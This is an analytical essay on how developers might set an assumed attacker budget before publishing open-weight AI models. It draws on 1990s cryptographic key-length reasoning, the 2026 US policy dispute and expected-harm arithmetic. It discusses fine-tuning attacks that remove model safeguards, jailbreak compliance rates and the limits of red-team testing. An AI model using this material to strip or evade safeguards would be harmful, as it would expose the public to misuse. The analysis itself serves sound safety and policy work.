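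Setting the assumed threat at what the defender can handle would also work badly for open weights. Researchers have broken many safeguards with fine-tuning runs that would cost a few dollars of compute. If developers had to resist only the attackers they could reasonably stop, B would be a few dollars and almost every model would pass. The nuclear rules avoid this problem because they also require adequate protection of the public. The closest equivalent to that requirement is to keep the weights private when the developer can't resist a realistic attacker.

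### Why cryptographers could assume an intelligence agency

Cryptographers in the 1990s chose the opposite approach and prepared for the strongest attacker. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, and anyone who tries every possible key will eventually find the right one. Key length, measured in bits, determines how long that takes. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, worked out how quickly six attackers could find a key and how long a key each one made necessary. Their table, slightly simplified here, uses the fastest equipment they thought each attacker could afford:

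| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker using spare computer time | Tiny | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Hacker with a programmable chip | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
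| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

At the time, the US government generally limited exported mass-market encryption software to 40-bit keys. Two French graduate students had recently found such a key in a few days, at no cost, using idle computers at their school. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which may have been the most widely used cipher of the day, had a 56-bit key.

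Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits, enough to protect against the intelligence agency. They calculated that an agency spending $300 million would need about 70 days and $19 million to break each key of that length. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it doubles about 13 times in 20 years, so they added 14 bits and recommended a minimum of 90 for new systems.

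They could afford to do this because a b-bit key has 2ᵇ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. To hold off an attacker with M times as much money, the defender needs only

log₂ M

extra bits. The agency's budget is 750,000 times the $400 hacker's, and log₂ 750,000 is about 19.5, so 20 more bits cancel out the difference in money. The gap in the table is 25 bits because the agency could also build custom chips that test more keys per dollar. For the defender, meanwhile, encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Blaze and colleagues concluded that there was rarely any need to match the strength of encryption to the value of the information. Everyone could simply use the strongest.

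No known safeguard for open-weight models gives the defender a similar advantage. Stronger resistance can make a model less capable. TAR, for example, cut a model's score on a general test by more than half while only modestly reducing its compliance under attack. Methods with fewer side effects, such as data filtering, have no setting that doubles the attacker's work each time the developer turns it up, because filtering papers out of the training data more carefully doesn't make them harder to find elsewhere.

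The protection a safeguard can add is also limited, because an attacker never needs more computing than it takes to train a comparable model. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked, training from scratch took about 1,800 times as much computing as the 10,000-step attack. Since log₂ 1,800 is about 10.8, even a perfect safeguard could double the computing needed for that attack fewer than 11 times. By comparison, going from a 40-bit key to a 75-bit key doubles the attacker's work 35 times. The limit is higher for models that take more computing to train, but improving the safeguard can't raise it.

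Encryption depends on a secret key, which an attacker still lacks even with the scrambled message and full knowledge of how the cipher works. Open-weight models have no equivalent secret, because anyone who downloads one has all of its weights, and any knowledge the developer filtered out usually exists elsewhere.

Cryptographers are also uncertain about the best attack. Blaze and colleagues assumed that nobody would find a shortcut better than trying every key, and warned that cryptographers consider this "a rash assumption". But a designer could compensate by making keys two or three times as long as the minimum, with little extra effort. Researchers keep finding shortcuts against model safeguards, and developers have no safety margin they can add as easily.

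*Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* avoids choosing an attacker, because attackers are hard to identify and their power is hard to judge. Instead, it assumes that DES was secure enough for commercial use until 1982, then calculates the key length that gives the same margin of security in later years. Open-weight developers lack a comparable starting point. They could use OpenAI's seven-figure test of gpt-oss, but nobody has established that resisting that budget is enough.

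The cryptographers' choice is therefore weak support for assuming a state attacker. Planning for the strongest attacker made sense when it required giving up almost nothing, but for a capable open-weight model it may mean giving up the release and its benefits. Their treatment of time is a better guide because published weights, like an intercepted message, can remain available to attackers for decades. An attacker budget should include a date, because if computing kept getting cheaper at the rate Blaze and colleagues assumed, $1 million would buy as much in six years as $16 million buys now.

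### Who the attacker is in the 2026 dispute over open weights

Open weights became a major political issue in the United States in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry's campaign to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that performed nearly as well as leading American ones. Much of the dispute is about competition with China, and the participants often have different attackers in mind.

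Supporters of open weights published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Nvidia's copy has 25 signatories, and Microsoft's later copy has more than 250. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Venice, the company that commissioned an uncensored Mistral model. The only misusers they mention are "cybersecurity attackers". They want defenders to have comparable models, and they argue that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than a few companies can.

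This is a reasonable argument about criminals and other hackers, whose targets can also use the model to defend themselves. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, which the signatories don't mention. They acknowledge that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but don't discuss how much a restorer might spend. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That may suit software, but waiting for demonstrated harm in biology could lead to a great many deaths.

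Amodei replied three days later. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. He says this risk doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its own army and security services. His second fear is that people will misuse models for cyber or biological attacks, for which he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones. He worries especially about biology, where an attacker might move quickly while a defence takes years.

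Amodei proposes restrictions on chips and large-scale distillation, which would deal mainly with governments, and mandatory testing before release, which would deal with misusers. Like the nuclear rules, this leaves powerful states to the government and asks developers to guard against everyone else. But he doesn't discuss a government that could never build such a model and would download one instead. Chip controls might limit how widely that government could use the model, but eight H200s can run a compressed copy of a model as large as Inkling.

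Amodei also denies that Anthropic has ever advocated banning open weights. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the letter's signatories sell open ones, host them or build products on them.

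The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, proposes a bargain between the government and the leading AI companies. The companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

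The attackers in this proposal are mainly Chinese AI companies and the Chinese state. The institute worries that Chinese models write insecure code, repeat propaganda or contain hidden instructions. In those cases the model's developer is attacking the person who runs it, so restoration cost is irrelevant. The institute also mentions misuse, citing a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. But that test covers only attackers who don't modify the weights. After OpenAI's own fine-tuning, gpt-oss refused almost nothing, so a low jailbreak score gives little assurance once a model's weights are public. The independent evaluators would need to choose a restoration budget for the attacker, and the proposal's summary doesn't specify one.

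Export controls are aimed at foreigners, especially foreign governments. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to the National Law Review, the order reportedly relied partly on rules about military and intelligence uses, which suggests the department was thinking of states. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers.

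It could do that only because it hosted them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints", even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Chips are one obvious candidate. An earlier article in Just Security is more sceptical. It argues that controls on open models would be porous, and favours judging the risk of each model and choosing a suitable form of release over trying to keep public information from particular people. That seems the better approach for anyone worried about misuse in general, because a rule about nationality does nothing to stop a domestic terrorist or criminal.

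In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that China's government was apparently also considering limits on exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply but isn't doing so yet. If Beijing did cut it off, states that can't train their own models would have fewer new ones to download, and each new American release would matter more to them.

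Some opponents of restrictions don't assume a particular attacker. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater danger at present is government interference with innovation and liberty. That could be true of today's models but not of more capable ones, so it doesn't help a developer decide at what capability level to stop releasing weights.

The US government has so far declined to choose an attacker for open-weight releases. The Trump administration told leading AI companies in early August 2026 that open-weight models would stay outside its new voluntary safety-testing framework, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). The piece defends the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different security properties and that treating them identically would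 create paperwork without equal protection. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that companies should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights.

The Examiner piece is right that the two kinds of release need different tests. But that is a reason to design a test that includes fine-tuning, with an attacker budget that the government has chosen and can defend, rather than to grant an exemption that lets each developer choose its own.

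## Does any budget give a defensible release line?

A developer that has decided which attacker to worry about still needs a rule it can apply before publishing the weights. Four rules are plausible:

- The fixed-dollar rule assumes that an attacker can spend up to a set sum, such as $1 million.
- The fraction rule assumes that an attacker can spend a set share of what it would cost to train the model from scratch.
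- The full-budget rule permits release only if the model stays below the capability limit after the developer has put everything it reasonably can into making it dangerous.
- The expected-harm rule adds up the likely harm from every type of attacker and permits release if the total is acceptable.

The fixed-dollar, fraction and full-budget rules each set the attacker budget B in the requirement that U(B) ≤ K. The expected-harm rule does not use a single budget. A useful rule must be measurable, stay valid after release and allow the release of some models worth publishing.

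| Rule | Can testers measure it? | Does it stay valid after release? | Does it permit useful releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dollars | Partly; spending is easy to record, but the result depends on the testers' skill | Not for long, because attacks get cheaper | Yes, if the sum is moderate |
| Fraction of training cost | Partly, for the same reason | The fraction may hold while its dollar value falls | Yes, at low fractions |
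| Developer's full budget | Better than the others, if the developer has a strong team | Longer than the others, if the model passes with room to spare | Yes, but fewer as models improve |
| Expected harm | Poorly; nobody knows how many people intend harm | Only while the estimates hold | Yes, including some models that attackers can restore |

### A fixed sum

Outsiders can check a budget set in dollars. An auditor can confirm that a developer spent $1 million attacking its own model, and a regulator can ask every developer to spend the same amount. The budget can also be fairly high without blocking every release, since gpt-oss passed OpenAI's seven-figure test.

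A cleverer attacker can do more with the same budget, so the estimated cost of breaking a model depends partly on how clever the attacker is assumed to be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what two kinds of attacker would pay to find a reusable jailbreak for various hosted models. One screens each candidate cheaply and fully tests only the promising ones, while the other fully tests every candidate. The cost estimate for fine-tuning an open-weight model also depends partly on this assumption.

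A sum of money also leaves out what the attacker already has, such as data an established criminal group has collected. The rule therefore needs to state data and skill separately and include a date.

### A fraction of the training cost

The fraction rule compares the cost of restoring a model with the cost of training it from scratch. If restoration costs 1% as much, publishing the weights saves 99% of the training cost for an attacker who could have trained the model. This is a sensible way to measure what the release gives a rich attacker, but it means little for attackers who could never have afforded to train the model.

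The rule also ties the assumed attacker's budget to the model's training cost, which doesn't affect how much money potential misusers have. At 1%, the budget would be about $320 for the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, $42,000 for gpt-oss-120b and $780,000 for a model that cost as much as GPT-4. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here too, because a cheap, specialised model would face the weakest test.

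The fraction does stay accurate longer than a dollar figure. If training and restoration get cheaper at the same rate, a model that needed 1% of its training cost to restore will still need 1%. But that 1% gives less protection as costs fall. After a tenfold fall, the $42,000 for gpt-oss-120b would be $4,200, which many more people could afford.

### The developer's full budget

The full-budget rule comes closest to measuring U(B) directly, because a capable team makes a real attempt. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the nearest published example, although it had a short deadline and incomplete data.

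One problem is that a start-up with $50,000 for testing would face an easier test than OpenAI, even if the start-up's model were more dangerous. The rule therefore needs a minimum budget, or outside testers who can make up for a small developer's limited resources.

The rule also gives no credit for a safeguard that the developer's own team can remove. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that such safeguards may still be worth having because they can deter opportunists who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Commey's model compares the misuse they deter with the trouble they cause defenders. For illustration, Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the value of defensive work by 13%. Actual deterrence is probably much lower once an uncensored copy is easy to find.

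As models improve, fewer will pass the full-budget rule. A model that can do advanced biology for scientists may be hard to keep below a biological limit when its own developer is trying to make it exceed that limit. The rule would then allow only models well behind the frontier, or narrow models without the dangerous knowledge.

### What a failed attack can show

All three of these rules depend on testers attacking a model and failing to make it too dangerous, but a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If someone restores a capability for $5,000, we know that restoring it costs at most $5,000. A failed $1 million attack gives at best a lower bound on the cost, and only for the methods and data the testers used, so someone else's $5,000 attack might still work.

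Repeated failures help less than one might expect. Suppose that each run has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, and that all n runs fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can rule out only values of p above

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. After 40 failed runs, the number Hossain and colleagues used for each pairing of model and attack, p could still be about 7%. If 100 outsiders then made one attempt each with that chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed runs.

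That calculation is also generous to the testers, because it assumes outsiders will try the same kind of attack the testers did. *AI Security Leaderboard* treats ten jailbreaks that vary a single technique as one working idea, and ten different techniques as ten separate weaknesses. By the same reasoning, 40 failed attempts with one kind of fine-tuning are weak evidence about any other kind.

A developer that filtered its training text can give testers the documents it removed. The testers can then measure what restoration costs someone who already has the data, and the developer can separately estimate what it would cost an outsider to collect it. Wallace and colleagues did not do this, so their result leaves both costs unknown.

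Even a good test leaves a lot of doubt about the remaining risk. Tse and colleagues point out that estimates of this risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled service, and they want developers to report that uncertainty with the estimate.

### Adding up the expected harm

The expected-harm rule doesn't require the developer to pick one attacker. Take an invented population of 1,000,000 hobbyists, 100 criminal or terrorist groups and 20 states. Suppose that in a given year one hobbyist in a million would attempt a serious attack with a restored model, and one group or state in a hundred would. The expected number of attempts is

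1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 + 100 × 1/100 + 20 × 1/100 = 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2.

This is the total if restoration is free or if someone has shared a restored copy. If restoration costs more than hobbyists can pay, and nobody shares the result, the total falls to 1.2. If only states can pay, it falls to 0.2.

If the developer is willing to accept 1.5 attempts a year, these figures imply that the model has to resist hobbyists but not groups. The table below changes one group's intent at a time by a factor of ten. All the numbers are invented.

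| Change to the intent figures | Attempts if free or shared | If too expensive for hobbyists | If only states can pay | Whom the model must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Hobbyists |
| Hobbyists 10 times as likely | 11.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Hobbyists |
| Hobbyists a tenth as likely | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Nobody |
| Groups 10 times as likely | 11.2 | 10.2 | 0.2 | Hobbyists and groups |
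| Groups a tenth as likely | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Nobody |
| States 10 times as likely | 4 | 3 | 2 | Everyone, including states |
| States a tenth as likely | 2.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 | Hobbyists |

So a tenfold change in one guess can move the required budget from zero to that of a state. It also depends on how many attempts the developer would accept. If the developer would accept only 0.5, then under the original figures the model would have to resist groups as well as hobbyists.

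A tenfold error is easy to make here. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether many poorly resourced people or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. They treat an attack as a series of steps that the attacker must complete. According to the abstract, a biological event would probably have a powerful perpetrator, even though weaker ones are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker perpetrators can quickly become the more likely source.

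A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a hobbyist has a 10% chance of completing each step and a state has a 90% chance. If a million hobbyists and 20 states all try an attack that takes six steps, the hobbyists can expect one success and the states about 11. If the attack takes three steps, the hobbyists can expect 1,000 successes and the states about 15. A restored model that takes over some of the steps could therefore make hobbyists much more important than past attacks suggest.

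The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If so, counting past attempts underestimates intent. This is one person's judgement, but the historical record is too thin to refute it.

Besides the number of attempts, the developer has to account for the added chance of success (as in the earlier formula), the damage a success would do, and what attackers could get elsewhere. In Commey's illustrative settings, sophisticated adversaries who can't get the model find an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year. The chance that they still lack one after a year is e^(−0.95), or about 39%. At that point, the release adds only about 39% as much to their expected capability as it would if they had no other source.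 Opportunists with no other source gain the full amount.

Sharing can undo the benefit of a high restoration cost. If only states can restore the invented model but there is a 10% chance that a copy leaks to everyone, the expected number of attempts is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.4,

twice the figure without leaks.

A developer that wants to publish could choose inputs that favor release, and nobody could easily prove those inputs wrong. Commey ran a fuller welfare model, which included the benefits of openness, on three sets of 2,048 input combinations. Controlled access was the best policy for 7.7% of the combinations when the inputs varied over narrow ranges, and for 32.3% when they varied over wide ones. The difference shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's assumptions, though the percentages aren't probabilities.

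### From attacker effort to risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how one could use measurements of attackers' effort in such an argument. Its example is a hosted assistant that might help novices, whom it defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

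The developer first pays a red team, people who try to break the safeguards, to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. It records how long they need. Experts then estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time invested, and how much time novices would be willing to invest. The annual risk is

a × D × (the average chance of success over the times that people would invest),

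where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. Safeguards reduce the risk by using up time that the novice would otherwise spend on the attack. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant leaves the part that the assistant adds.

In this invented example, safeguards add nine months to a novice's work. A novice willing to spend a year therefore gets only three months of useful help.

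| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with an unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 80% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| One year | 20% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes in 10 attempts | | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The safeguards cut the expected successes from 0.8 to 0.1 because most novices give up before succeeding. This estimate connects the effort a safeguard demands with the effort attackers are likely to make, which a dollar budget alone does not do.

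The method needs changing for open weights because a restorer does the work only once, while a user of a hosted model may have to get around the safeguards repeatedly. If someone shares a restored copy, nobody else needs to do the nine months of extra work, and the expected successes per 10 attempts return to 0.8. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone shares a copy, there is a 41% chance that one will be available after five years. The expected successes for attempts made at that point would be about 0.39, nearly four times the figure at release.

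Clymer and colleagues deal with a similar problem, a jailbreak that works on every request, by having the developer keep testing after release. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after such a jailbreak appears, because novices still need time to carry out an attack. They give the developer one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. A developer that has published the weights can do neither, so its safety case has to show that the risk would be acceptable even after the safeguards failed, or that nobody is likely to restore and share the model while doing so would still be dangerous.

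The most direct way to make that argument is to show that the model lacks the capability. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers arguing that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be convincing evidence of this. But they describe data filtering and circuit breaking for open-weight models as "useful – but not unbreakable", a level of protection too weak to support the argument on its own.

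Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume a fixed number of attempts a year, although a well-publicised restored model might attract more. Their definition of a novice is still a useful warning, because someone with $30,000 could pay for far more processor time than the published attacks on tamper-resistant models needed.

### How much margin to leave

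A developer can allow for cheaper attacks by testing with a larger budget than it expects attackers to have. Suppose that the price of computing halves every two years and that better methods halve the computing needed every year. Both rates are invented. Together they halve the cost of an attack one and a half times a year, so after three years it has fallen by a factor of

2^(1.5 × 3) ≈ 23.

To resist a $1 million attacker for three years, the developer would have to test with a budget of about $23 million today, more than five times the processor cost of training gpt-oss-120b. Unlike Blaze and colleagues, who could lengthen a key at almost no cost, a developer has to pay for its margin, and for a modest model that margin soon costs more than replacing the model.

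It may be cheaper to leave the margin in the capability limit. In the invented example from the beginning, $1,000 of fine-tuning raised a model's score to 45 and $1 million raised it to 70. That is 25 points for a thousandfold increase in spending, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase. If the pattern continued, a 23-fold fall in costs would let the $1 million attacker gain another 11 points. In general, if the score rises by s points for each tenfold increase in spending and costs fall by a factor of F, the margin should be

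s × log₁₀ F.

The developer would then publish only if the model scored at least 11 points below the limit in the $1 million test. Real scores may not rise so smoothly, but the developer can check this by testing at several budgets.

Neither kind of margin works if most of the assumed cost is for data, because that cost can vanish once someone shares the dataset. The only reliable way to account for this is to run the test with the data already supplied.

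### Staged release

Economists have long argued that an irreversible decision deserves more caution than a reversible one with the same expected value. *Metis AI* (2026) traces one version of the idea to Arrow and Fisher's 1974 work on "quasi-option value", the value of being able to act differently when new information arrives. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies similar reasoning to companies adopting AI, adds that proceeding in stages creates a real option only if a meaningful decision remains at the end.

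An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose that publishing a model is worth 100 units if it turns out to be safe and loses 500 if it doesn't, with a 10% chance of the bad outcome. Publishing at once has an expected value of

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

A trial through a hosted service costs 10 units and detects the danger 80% of the time, in which case the developer keeps the weights private. Assuming no false alarms, the expected value is now

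0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 − 10 = 70.

If the developer would publish whatever the trial showed, the expected value would be 30, and the trial would be a waste. A staged release is therefore good evidence of caution only if the developer says beforehand what result would stop it.

Casper and colleagues see staged deployment as a chance to spot unexpected uses and to change the safeguards or the release plan before the weights are public. It can also give selected defenders a head start, as Z.AI tried to do with GLM-5.3. Commey works out when that is likely to succeed. If defenders put their protection in place at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ a year, and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance that a given defender finishes first is

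μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)].

With defenders at μ = 2.5 and adversaries at λ = 0.95, a one-year early-access period succeeds about 70% of the time. With slower defenders (μ = 0.5) and faster adversaries (λ = 4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending the period barely helps. The formula doesn't account for leaks by the selected defenders or for protections that don't work. A developer should therefore judge an early-access period by how many defenders have finished rather than by its length in months.

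### Whether society's defences matter more

Some people would object that attention to the release line is misplaced because the harm depends mostly on how well society can defend itself. Tse and colleagues partly agree. In their framework, the same model can fall on either side of the threshold depending on how much harm society can absorb at the time of release. Thinking Machines Lab likewise asks whether the "ecosystem" is ready as well as whether the model is safe, and says that a model held back today may become less risky later.

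The invented figures partly support the objection. Raising the restoration cost beyond what hobbyists can pay cuts the total from 2.2 attempts to 1.2. Defences that halve the damage from every attack would do slightly more good, equivalent to cutting the total to 1.1. They would also work against states, and after someone shared a restored copy. Publishing a model can even improve defences. Commey concludes that withholding a model does not reduce the capability of a state that already has an equally good one, and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

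But a developer still needs a release line when defences improve. Better defences raise K, the capability that is safe to publish, and the developer still has to find out whether a restored model would exceed it. The developer also has to base K on the defences that exist at release. In cyber operations, it can reasonably give some credit for defenders' early access, but it can give very little in biology, where defences take much longer to build.

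### When each rule is defensible

The fixed-dollar rule is defensible as a common minimum if it specifies the data and skill the attacker is assumed to have and sets a date after which it no longer applies to new releases. Defending it also requires a reason to think that anyone with more money either already has a substitute or would keep the restored model private. Otherwise, a hobbyist could wait for someone richer to restore the model and share a copy.

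The fraction rule gives a defensible maximum budget. Once testers have spent what it would cost to train a comparable model, including its data and failed runs, spending more reveals little about what the weights add. The rule gives a bad minimum, because a low fraction of a small model's training cost may be less than a hobbyist can afford.

For harms that would be catastrophic and hard to reverse, as in biology, the full-budget rule is the easiest of the four to defend. A model passes only if testers who are at least as capable as the likely restorers, and who have the data the developer filtered out, find it well below the limit. A developer that can't assemble such a team can't honestly claim that its model passed.

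The expected-harm rule is defensible when the decision stays the same after the developer changes each intent estimate tenfold and assumes that someone shares a restored copy. Cyber operations come closer to meeting this condition than biology, because attacks are frequent enough to provide data and victims can often recover. Where one success could kill millions of people, a low expected number of attempts is a weak reason to release, especially when the developer had to guess that number.
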